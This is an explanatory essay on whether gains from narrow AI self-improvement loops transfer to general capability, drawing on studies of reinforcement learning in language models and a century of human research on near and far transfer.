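# Does skill gained through narrow self-improvement loops transfer to general capability?

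## What transfer is and how a self-improvement loop works

Transfer of learning is the effect that practice at one task has on performance at another. Psychologists have studied it in people for over a century, for instance by testing whether learning Latin improves pupils' logical thinking or playing chess improves their mathematics. The same question now applies to AI because many systems improve through a kind of practice, in which the system attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

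This kind of practice works best where a program can check the results. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a language model for correct final answers, and the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model remained limited at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek added training on other material for its main model. Forecasts about AI, however, mostly concern all cognitive work, and some describe a takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Whether gains in mathematics and programming support such forecasts depends on how much those gains transfer to general capability, meaning competence across most cognitive tasks, including ones the system never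 trained for.

### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is improvement on tasks much like the trained one, while far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives an example of each. A person who can cook spaghetti Bolognese will also manage chicken pasta, which is near transfer. If knowing mathematics helped with Latin, that would be far transfer. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala concede that some cases are ambiguous but think most are easy to classify. They also mention finer grades, such as "nearest" and "less near" transfer.

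The words "share little" are vague, because two tasks can be alike in one respect and unlike in another. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this vagueness for a century of stalled argument and broke distance down into nine dimensions. Three concern content, or what the learner carries over, and six concern context, or when and where the learner has to use it. The table shows how they apply to two cases. One is a child who takes chess lessons at school and sits a mathematics test some months later. The other is a language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained on mathematics problems alone and then tested on programming, medical questions, planning, conversation and following instructions.

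| Dimension | Chess lessons, then a mathematics test | Mathematics training, then other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill (a set procedure or a general principle) | Chess patterns, or a habit of thinking ahead | Solution methods, or a habit of checking steps |
| Performance change (speed, accuracy or approach) | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Memory demands (does the learner get a hint that the skill applies?) | No hint | No hint |
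| Knowledge domain | Chess to mathematics | Mathematics to code, medicine, conversation |
| Physical context | Often the same school | No clear counterpart |
| Temporal context | Months | No forgetting, as the model stays fixed after training |
| Functional context (the purpose of the task) | A game, then an exam | Exam-like questions, then more of these or a user's request |
| Social context | An opponent, then nobody | Mostly nobody, though some tests use dialogue |
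| Modality | Board and pieces, then paper | Text in both |

Chess and the mathematics test differ on most rows of the table. The language model's case is far in knowledge domain but near in several other respects, so "far transfer" may describe a shorter distance for a model than for a child. Barnett and Ceci concluded that giving a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided, because each study combines the dimensions differently. Gobet and Sala disagree. They treat whether different kinds of training have different effects as a hypothesis, and they pool the studies to test it. In *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) still see little agreement among psychologists on when skills generalise, partly because "context" means physical surroundings in memory research and similarity of mental operations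 in education research.

With AI models, researchers can control how much the test problems differ from the training problems. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained a small language model on 64 programming-contest problems, then tested it on problems that shared less and less with those 64, removing one shared feature at a time. Under reinforcement learning (training by reward), the success rate rose by 46 percentage points on the training problems. It rose by 38 points when the same problems required C++ instead of Python, and by 14 when the same underlying task had a new story. The gain was 8 points on different problems from the same family of algorithms, and 12 on contest problems not deliberately linked to the originals. The gain shrank as the problems became less similar, though not evenly. All the test problems still came from contest programming,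 so any transfer here is near transfer.

### The loop, step by step

A self-improvement loop has four parts. The system attempts a task. A verifier, which is a program or a rule, scores the attempt. An update changes the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Then the system gets harder tasks, because it would stop learning once it could solve every task it was given.

In games, the attempt is a whole game that the system plays against itself, which is called self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built the program AlphaZero around a neural network that takes a board position and puts out a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose moves. At the end of the game the rules supply the score: −1 for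 a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The update then adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's estimate of it, so the squared term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The middle term pulls the network's own move probabilities **p** towards the probabilities **π** produced by the search, which are usually better. The final term keeps the parameters small. The improved network plays both sides of the next games, so the tasks get harder without anyone having to supply new ones.

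AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applies much the same scheme to mathematics. It works in Lean, a formal language whose core program, the kernel, can check a proof completely. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt as a series of tactics, small programs that each move the proof forward by a step. The kernel determines whether a proof succeeds, as the rules of chess determine who wins AlphaZero's games. Each tactic takes one point off the score, so shorter proofs score better. Mathematics has no opponent that gets harder to beat as the system improves, so the team had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Even inaccurate translations were usable, since the system could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.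 For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof also practises on variants of it, such as simplifications and generalisations.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own coding exercises. Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. Its answer is checked by running the code in Python, and the basic reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model also gets a reward for writing the exercise. This reward is 0 if the model always or never solves the exercise, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate, which favours the hardest exercises that the model can still sometimes solve. For example, the reward is 0.75 for an exercise that the model solves in two attempts out of eight, and 0.25 for one that it solves in six.

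A self-improvement loop depends on its verifier. Guo and colleagues attribute their success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. Nobody has a verifier for essays or business plans that is comparable to Lean's kernel.

### Base models and further training

AlphaZero started with only random parameters and the rules of the game, while language models start with much more knowledge. A **base model** is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, but has had no further training. It has some knowledge of most subjects, which complicates claims about transfer. If training on mathematics raises a model's score in biology, a reasoning skill may have carried over, or the model may just have become more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining.

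**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model further on example answers, often written by another model. It raises the probability the model assigns to each example, so the model learns by imitation. AlphaProof went through this stage before its main loop, using about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** (RLVR) trains a model by checking whether its answers are correct, without the examples of reasoning used in SFT. Training maximises the expected reward E[*r*(*y*, *y*\*)], where *y* is the model's answer, *y*\* is the correct one, and *r* is the verifier's score. DeepSeek's version samples a group of answers to each question and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

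**On-policy training** is training on outputs the model has just produced, where "policy" means the model's current way of choosing what to do. RLVR is normally on-policy, and SFT on another model's answers is not. The two also differ in how far their gains transfer. Zhang and colleagues used SFT on the same 64 problems and compared it with reinforcement learning at about the same success rate on those problems. SFT gained 20 points in C++ but nothing when the problems' story changed, and the model ended 2 to 6 points below its starting score on the other contest problems.

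### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on the trained task. Suppose a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 and its score in an untrained subject rises from 50 to 54. In points, the ratio is 4/20, or 0.2. In relative terms, the mathematics score rises by 50% and the other score by 8%, so the ratio is 0.16. Zhang and colleagues also use a scale that divides each gain by the room left for improvement. On that scale, the model gains 20 of the 60 points it was missing in mathematics and 4 of the 50 it was missing in the other subject, so the ratio is 0.24.

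These small differences grow when the starting scores are far apart. If the untrained subject had gone from 10 to 14, the ratio in points would still be 0.2, but the ratio of relative gains would be 0.8.

Researchers have not agreed on a scale for measuring transfer. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports the change in percentage points on each subject after reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions from a single subject, and finds that transfer varies sharply with the training subject. Huan and colleagues average relative gains over several benchmarks, then divide the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics. They express the result as a percentage and call it the Transferability Index. This index can mislead. One of their SFT models scored +741.5 on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, while the model they trained with reinforcement learning scored +79.6. The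 SFT model's score was high partly because its mathematics average rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, which made the divisor small. Nearly all of its gain elsewhere came from one planning benchmark, where the base model scored 10.7 and the trained model 69.3. It got worse on two of the other three benchmarks, and without the planning benchmark its index would be about −25. Reports of a transfer ratio should therefore include both gains, and preferably the individual benchmark results.

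### Three routes from a narrow gain to a general one

There are three ways in which a gain on checkable tasks could become general, and they call for different evidence.

In the most direct kind of transfer, **the skill itself carries over**. A model that has practised proofs may have learned to check intermediate steps, which may help it with a legal argument. To test for this, researchers measure the trained model on other subjects without further training. Results so far are mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that two models which had practised only on self-made code exercises improved in mathematics by 10.9 and 15.2 points. AlphaZero's skill, by contrast, did not transfer between games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi, or Japanese chess, cannot play Go well. Transfer may also be stronger from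 open-ended to checkable work than in the other direction. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with a verifier (RLVR) to training with a reward model, a learned scorer that can grade answers no program can check. Reward-model training on chat prompts improved mathematics nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did, but RLVR reached a plateau on open-ended tasks, whatever the prompts.

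Practice might instead **improve the ability to learn**. The system would start an unfamiliar task no better than before, but would learn it faster. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who wanted their pupils to be able to "learn for themselves" after school. Detecting this effect requires measuring how performance changes with experience, which a single test score cannot show. *LatentGym* (2026) measures this in language models by giving them series of related tasks that share a hidden structure. When the hidden structure shifted away from what training had covered, a model trained across whole series earned 26% more total reward than one trained on single tasks. Total reward mixes starting skill with learning, but the model trained across series also improved between the first task and the last in five of six environments. These results cover learning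 within a series of similar tasks, which is much narrower than learning a new profession.

The remaining possibility is that **the system does AI research that yields a better successor**. The system itself can stay narrow while it writes code, runs experiments and finds a better way to train models, and the resulting model is more generally capable. In AlphaZero's case, humans did the research. No network transferred its skill from Go to chess, but the people who had designed the training method for Go could reuse it to get a superhuman player of each game. An AI system that did their part of the work could use a narrow skill to produce a more general successor, and forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on something of this kind. However, it would have to be good at more than checkable coding, since research also involves decisions that no program can score quickly, such as which experiment is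 worth running.

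## What training studies in people found

Much of the research on transfer in people goes back to experiments from the start of the twentieth century. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on one task, trained them on a related task until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the first test. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s* on a printed page. In the tests before and after, they marked other things, such as misspelled words or words of a certain length.

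In another experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After they had made one or two thousand guesses, Thorndike and Woodworth tested them without feedback on areas of the same shape and of different shapes. With one exception, people improved less on the test than they had in training, and less on new shapes than on the familiar one. Some did not improve on the test at all. The exception was a person who had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it, a correction that helps with any shape.

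Some of the learning was even narrower. One person was typically off by 6.2 square centimetres when guessing an area of 41, but by only 3.1 for an area of 42. In four of the six series of guesses that Thorndike and Woodworth analysed, such jumps between neighbouring sizes were too large and too frequent to be due to chance. They concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two have identical elements, such as a habit or idea.

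They had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come simply from taking the tests twice. If so, the true transfer was even smaller than it looked. They also tried only closely related tasks, because everyday observation and their own preliminary work suggested that practice at noticing words would not help with tasks like mental arithmetic. They acknowledged that they did not test whether training improved the ability to learn. Most of the later studies described below have the same gap, since they test people once before training and once just after.

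### How to read a training study

Later researchers usually compare a trained group with a control group, which does not get the training. They express the difference as an effect size, so that they can combine results from tests with different scoring. The largest synthesis of this research, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, uses an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

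*g* = [(*G*ₜ − *G*꜀) / *SD*] × [1 − 3/(4*N* − 9)]

Here *G*ₜ is the trained group's average gain between the two tests and *G*꜀ is the control group's. *SD* is the standard deviation of the scores before training, which measures how much people's scores differ. *N* is the number of participants, and the second bracket corrects a slight upward bias in small samples.

Suppose that 20 people do memory exercises for a month, 20 others do not, and everyone takes an IQ test before and after. The trained group's average rises from 100 to 106, and the control group's rises from 100 to 103 because people tend to do better the second time. The difference in gains is 3 points, which is 0.2 of the IQ test's standard deviation of 15. Multiplying by 0.98, the correction for a sample of 40, leaves *g* at about 0.2, so the average trained person would score higher than about 58% of the control group. Without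 the control group, the gain from training would have looked like 6 points instead of 3.

The choice of control group also matters. A passive control group carries on as usual, while the trained group gets attention from the researchers, a new activity and a reason to expect improvement, any of which could raise its scores. An active control group does a different activity that takes similar effort, which should produce the same expectations. Sala and colleagues count a control group as active only if its activity is engaging and mentally demanding, such as searching for targets on a screen, but not watching videos or filling in questionnaires.

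The control group's activity can greatly affect a study's results. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that ran more than ten studies of a memory exercise for older adults and found medium to large benefits in nearly all of them, including on tasks unlike the exercise. The control groups in these studies often filled in biographical questionnaires. Another study compared the same exercise with a demanding visual search task and found small gains on tasks similar to the exercise and none on tasks very different from it.

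Publication bias is another source of error, because journals are more likely to accept studies that find an effect. Small studies make this worse. According to Sala and colleagues, the typical training study has about 20 people in each group, which gives it a good chance of detecting an effect only if *g* is around 0.9. To detect an effect of 0.3 as reliably, it would need about 175 people in each group. A small study that finds a significant effect has therefore probably overestimated it.

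Researchers can estimate the size of this bias by comparing small studies with large ones. Without bias, the results of small studies should vary more than those of large ones, but around the same average. If the small studies show systematically larger effects, some with disappointing results have probably gone unpublished. One correction plots each study's effect against its margin of error, fits a line through the points, and extends it to a margin of error of zero to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study.

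### The pooled results for cognitive training

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses, a method called second-order meta-analysis. Their data included 1,555 effect sizes from 332 samples, with 21,968 participants in total. Most of the studies were about working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. A typical exercise is the n-back task, in which people watch a sequence of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a set number of steps earlier. The exercise gets harder as they improve, much as the tasks do in a self-improvement loop.

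The researchers built three models. The first covers the effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks (near transfer). The second covers its effect on more distant skills such as reasoning, language and processing speed. The third adds video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine video games with physical exercise. The table gives the average effect size in each model, first for all studies and then for those with active control groups.

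| Model | Samples | All control groups | All, corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory training, near transfer | 99 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2. Memory training, far transfer | 119 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. All training, far transfer | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remains after both corrections, at 0.19, which would be about 3 points on an IQ scale. It varies with age, from 0.49 in typically developing children to 0.14 in adults. Far transfer is 0.12 before the corrections, or slightly under 2 IQ points, and disappears after them.

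Even the near transfer may occur only because people who practise one memory task learn strategies that suit others, without any increase in their memory capacity. Sala and colleagues favour this explanation. They argue that working memory correlates strongly with reasoning, so a real increase in capacity should have improved reasoning too.

When the first correction for publication bias gave no clear sign of an effect, the researchers generally chose the estimate closest to zero. This rule favours a null result, although it also discarded some implausibly negative estimates, and they admit that any such choice is partly arbitrary. But the conclusion does not depend much on the rule. With active control groups, far transfer is only 0.03 or 0.04 even without correcting for publication bias, so the type of control group accounts for most of the drop.

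Gobet and Sala later presented the far-transfer results separately for each kind of training. In the table below, the first effect size is uncorrected and includes all control groups, while the second is corrected for publication bias and includes only active control groups.

| Training and population | Samples | Effect, all controls | Samples with active controls | Effect, active controls, corrected |
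|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 25 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 18 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.02 |
| Working memory, adults | 44 | 0.12 | 27 | 0.00 |
| Working memory, older adults | 32 | 0.13 | 16 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 32 | 0.08 | 25 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 16 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 10 | 0.04 | 4 | −0.03 |
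| Music, children | 36 | 0.19 | 18 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 9 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Exergames, older adults | 11 | 0.15 | 8 | −0.02 |

The estimates in the final column are all close to zero, but the evidence behind them is uneven. The chess estimate rests on three samples. For action video games, using active control groups did not reduce the uncorrected effect, which was 0.10 with them and 0.08 overall, so the null result depends on the correction for publication bias.

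Chess research also shows how much study quality matters. Sala and Gobet's earlier review reported that chess lessons improved children's mathematics by 0.38 standard deviations, which would be a substantial benefit. But only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and it found an overall effect of 0.10. Sala and colleagues later required studies to have a test before the training, objective measures and no self-selected groups, which excluded 18 of the 24 studies in the original chess meta-analysis. With three studies added to the remaining six, the average effect across all outcomes was 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

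Gobet and Sala argue that mixed results in the cognitive training literature don't necessarily mean that some programmes work and others don't, as supporters often claim, because small samples can produce such differences by chance. They cite a meta-analysis textbook that lists 30 simulated studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. A computer generated the results at random from a single true correlation of 0.33, yet the listed correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56. Readers can easily find patterns in them, such as a stronger link in large organisations, that come only from the small samples.

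The second-order analysis found that sampling error could also account for the differences in far transfer between the ten rows of the table. Gobet and Sala apply similar reasoning to the idea that training helps only some people. If the average effect is zero and some people benefit, the training must harm others, and there is no obvious reason why memory exercises would do that.

Most of these studies use cognitive or school tests as outcomes. Companies also sell cognitive training to professional sports teams. In *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, Fransen (2024) looked for evidence that such training improves performance on the field. A systematic review that Fransen discusses contained only one study with a sports-related outcome. In that study, nine footballers who had trained with a commercial tool got better ratings from their coaches for passing than seven teammates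 who had done another activity, but not for dribbling or shooting.

### Disputes over working memory and music

Some meta-analyses have been more favourable. One by Au and colleagues (2015), discussed by Sala and colleagues, found that n-back training improved fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, by 0.24 standard deviations. In reply, Dougherty and colleagues (2016) reported that the effect disappeared in studies with active control groups.

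Au and colleagues have since compared passive and active control groups across many meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference in performance. If they are right, something other than expectation and attention must explain the contrast in the tables above. Gobet and Sala object that this comparison counted some studies more than once, included nothing published after 2016, and mixed near transfer with far transfer. The mixing matters because Gobet and Sala's own results show little or no placebo effect for near transfer, so including it would dilute any difference. They accept that some kinds of training, including video games, have no placebo effect. For working memory training, they put the placebo effect on far transfer at 0.15 to 0.20 at most, which is about as large as the training's apparent benefits.

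A more recent synthesis, *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024), combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.335. The trials covered memory exercises, mindfulness, video games and physical activity. The outcome was always working memory itself, so the result supports the claim that people can get better at working-memory tasks, but leaves open whether they also reason or learn better. Syed and colleagues had expected memory exercises to work best, but found no significant difference between the four approaches. They searched for studies in February 2022, so the synthesis does not include later trials.

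The dispute over music is harder to settle. In 2020 Sala and Gobet published a larger meta-analysis of music lessons for children, with 54 studies and 6,984 participants. The overall effect was 0.184, but in studies with active control groups it was 0.056, not significantly different from zero. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data with the same software and reached the opposite conclusion.

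Their main objection is to the activities chosen for the active control groups. In some studies, one group of children had music lessons while the other practised phonological skills, such as recognising the sounds that make up words. Both groups then took a test of phonological skills, which measured far transfer for the music group but near transfer for the control group. If the two groups did equally well, music may have helped about as much as direct practice did, so the result doesn't show that music had no effect.

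Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 effect sizes with this problem, 18 of which involved phonological training. They then removed studies that had not tested the children beforehand, along with seven unusually influential results. The remaining studies gave an effect of 0.234, equivalent to about 3.5 IQ points. Two other recent meta-analyses had found effects of 0.26 and 0.28. Bigand and Tillmann accept that the effect is small, but argue that it is worthwhile because the activity is cheap and children enjoy it. They compare it with homework, for which one large review of educational research found an effect of 0.29.

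The objection to unfair control groups is a good one, and in principle it applies to any study whose control activity resembles the test. But the figure of 0.234 includes many studies with passive control groups, which are the most open to placebo effects. Bigand and Tillmann found no significant difference between studies with active and passive groups (*p* = 0.163), but with so few active-control studies, that is weak evidence that no difference exists. They say that proving a causal effect will require new studies with random assignment, fair active control groups and tests before and after training. A small benefit from music is therefore possible, and would be an exception to the general pattern.

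### Schooling and test scores

Schooling is the clearest case of learning that raises scores on general cognitive tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 effect sizes from 42 datasets with 615,812 participants. They found that each additional year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points (about 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations), compared with approximately zero for the cognitive training programmes above.

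The difficulty with such research is that children who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in education longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies with one of three designs that deal with this problem:

- **Earlier test scores.** Some studies test people before they differ in their amount of schooling and again afterwards, often decades later. Researchers can then compare people who had similar scores to begin with.
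- **Changes in the law.** In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, at different times in different municipalities. Men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, and each extra year of school raised their scores by about 3.7 points.
- **Birthdays near a cutoff.** Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling. A study of over 12,000 Israeli children found that a year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age.

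Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found the benefits in every broad category of ability they examined, and the benefits lasted. In the studies that controlled for earlier scores, the average age at the later test was 63.

It is less clear whether schooling raises general ability or a collection of separate skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob define intelligence as the score on a cognitive test. A pupil might do better on many tests because some general capacity has improved, or because school has taught vocabulary, arithmetic, and ways of approaching test questions, each of which helps on different tests. The type of test gives a partial clue. In the studies based on birthdays, 38 of the 86 effect sizes came from tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, so some of that gain is ordinary learning. In the other two designs, only 8 of 56 came from such tests, and most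 of the rest measured skills further from the curriculum, such as reasoning and memory.

Sala and colleagues accept that the effect of education is consistent, but they describe its influence on general ability as modest. They argue that if years of demanding schoolwork do so little, a few weeks of training can hardly do more. To measure the effect of training, Gobet and Sala suggest giving people several tests of each ability and using a statistical model to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each one. A rise in the common part would suggest that the underlying ability had improved.

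Even if schooling raises general ability, it does so through many subjects studied over many years, with reading and writing in nearly all of them. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of broad training than for transfer from a single skill.

A recent trial comes closer to testing a single skill. In *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, Gilbert and Kim (2026) followed up a reading programme in an American school district. The district had randomly assigned 30 schools to teach the programme or carry on as usual. Children in the programme read about science and social studies from first to third grade. Because of the pandemic, the other schools also received the third-grade lessons, so the study compares three years of the programme with one. Children who had all three years did better in both reading and mathematics,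 even 14 months after the programme ended.

Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading accounts for about half of the gain in mathematics. The source of the other half is unknown. The mathematics test relied heavily on word problems. In one, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and the pupil has to work out Thursday's order. The subtraction is simple once the pupil has understood which order was larger. The reading and mathematics tests therefore demanded some of the same skills, so the transfer was less far than the difference in subjects suggests. Gilbert and Kim also cite a randomised trial by Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in which teaching reading comprehension raised reading scores by about 1 standard deviation and scores on mathematical word problems by about 0.5. That would be a transfer ratio of about 0.5, again between tasks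 that both require careful reading.

### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Skills can also fail to transfer within what looks like a single subject. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied children in India who sell goods in markets. Most of the children had spent years at school. In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities from 201 of them. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. At least 95% of the children got the sums right by their second try in each of three such purchases, mostly in their heads.

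The same children then took a standard school arithmetic test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, and only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another. When the researchers asked a similar division problem aloud, just 3% solved it, so reading was not the main problem. The children had not simply memorised prices either, since about half could solve made-up market problems with unfamiliar goods.

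A second study, of 400 working children in Delhi, tested how performance changed as problems became less familiar. When asked about goods they sold, at the usual price, 96% of the children answered correctly. This fell to 88% with a different price, 69% with a second item, and 61% with two items sold in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight. Some of the decline reflects harder sums, but the children also changed their methods. Only 4% used pen and paper for an item from their own stall, compared with 58% for arithmetic with no context. As the problems looked more like schoolwork, more children used school methods, which many had not mastered.

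Transfer from school arithmetic to market problems was also weak. Banerjee and colleagues gave the same tests to 200 Delhi schoolchildren of similar age who did not work in markets. On the written test, 56% of them could do the division, against 15% of the working children. But in a pretend market, only 51% to 69% worked out the right amount for each purchase, even with pen and paper and no time limit. Just 1% of the schoolchildren solved another applied problem, compared with more than a third of the working children.

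In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the knowledge domain barely changes here, since both settings require arithmetic, but the physical setting, the purpose of the calculation and the form of the question all change. These differences blocked most of the transfer for many children.

Banerjee and colleagues did not assign children at random to markets or schools, and the two groups differed in other ways. The schoolchildren had completed about one more grade on average, which could explain part of their advantage on the written test. The extra schooling cannot explain why the same child did well at a market stall and badly on a school test. Pressure to get the money right does not seem to explain this gap either, because randomly offering some of the working children in Delhi a reward for correct answers did not improve their performance.

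## Why skills stay narrow in people, and whether the reasons apply to AI models

Psychologists have three main explanations for why practice at one task rarely helps with a very different one. The two tasks may have too little in common, the skill may consist largely of patterns that occur only in the trained task, or people may know something useful but fail to notice that it applies. All three could be true, but they don't apply equally well to a language model.

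### Common elements and chess patterns

Thorndike and Woodworth thought that practice at one task helps with another only through elements the two tasks share. Someone who has learned the areas of many rectangles can judge a triangle's area by comparing it with a rectangle of about the same size, so the memory of that rectangle helps with both shapes. Such elements can be very specific. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, cite research showing that doctors' expertise transfers only partly between cardiology and neurology. Chess players' expertise also transfers only partly from the openings they specialise in to others.

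A weakness of the theory is that it gives no way to identify the elements in advance, so any result can be explained afterwards by saying that the two tasks did or didn't share one. Research on chess has made the idea of shared elements more concrete.

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players but are better at thinking of the right ones. The masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon repeated this memory test in *Perception in Chess* (1973) with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. When the positions came from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4.

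When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's memory was not better in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and remember each chunk as one item. If short-term memory holds about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing about four pieces in each chunk.

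In a further test, the master recognised the game behind four of nine positions but recalled those hardly better than the rest (83% of pieces against 79%), so the master was not simply remembering whole games. The study had only three participants, though its results agree closely with de Groot's. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, later research found that masters do slightly better on random positions too, perhaps because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance.

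Chunks, which are familiar configurations of pieces, can explain why chess skill stays narrow. Sala and Gobet describe expert play as relying largely on knowledge of tens of thousands of chunks, and none of these occurs in algebra. Chase and Simon add that years of practice replace slow, deliberate reasoning with fast recognition. If so, an expert may use less general reasoning when playing than a novice does.

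### Failing to notice an analogy

People sometimes fail to transfer a solution even when two tasks share it. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

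Before working on this problem, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups, which approach along different roads and arrive together. In some conditions, students also got a hint that a story they had read might help. The table shows how many students thought of the converging rays, counting incomplete versions of the idea.

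| What the students did first | Hint? | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Read no story | No | 8% |
| Read the fortress story and could look back at it | Yes | 76% |
| Memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones | Yes | 92% |
| Memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones | No | 20% |
| Memorised only the fortress story | No | 41% |
| The same students as in the row above, asked again | Yes | 76% |

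The contrast between 92% and 20% comes from only 27 students, but it is too large to attribute to chance, and Bauernschmidt has since replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Students in both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. Nearly all who received the hint found the solution, even though it did not tell them which story to use or how. Most students without the hint therefore had the knowledge they needed but did not think to use it.

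Even with a hint, students did worse when the two problems were alike only in their solution. Gick and Holyoak wrote another version of the story, in which the general again sends small groups down many roads, but this time to put on an impressive parade. Only 49% of students who read this version found the converging rays. Analogies can also mislead. In another experiment, 24 students suggested that the general send small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of them then suggested spreading the radiation over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 students did.

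Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe how people who study more than one example could form a general rule, or schema, that is easier to apply to a new problem than any single example. For the fortress and tumour problems, the rule would be to split a force that is too strong for its surroundings and bring the parts together at the target.

### Why chess players do well on intelligence tests

Chess players do better than other people on tests of general ability, which may seem odd if chess skill stays narrow. *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) combined seven studies with 485 participants and found that chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests related to intelligence, or about 7 IQ points. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, a 2016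 meta-analysis, puts the correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning at 0.24, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

These figures could mean that chess makes people more intelligent, or that intelligent people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Comparing players with non-players cannot show which explanation is right, but an experiment can, because the researchers decide who learns chess.

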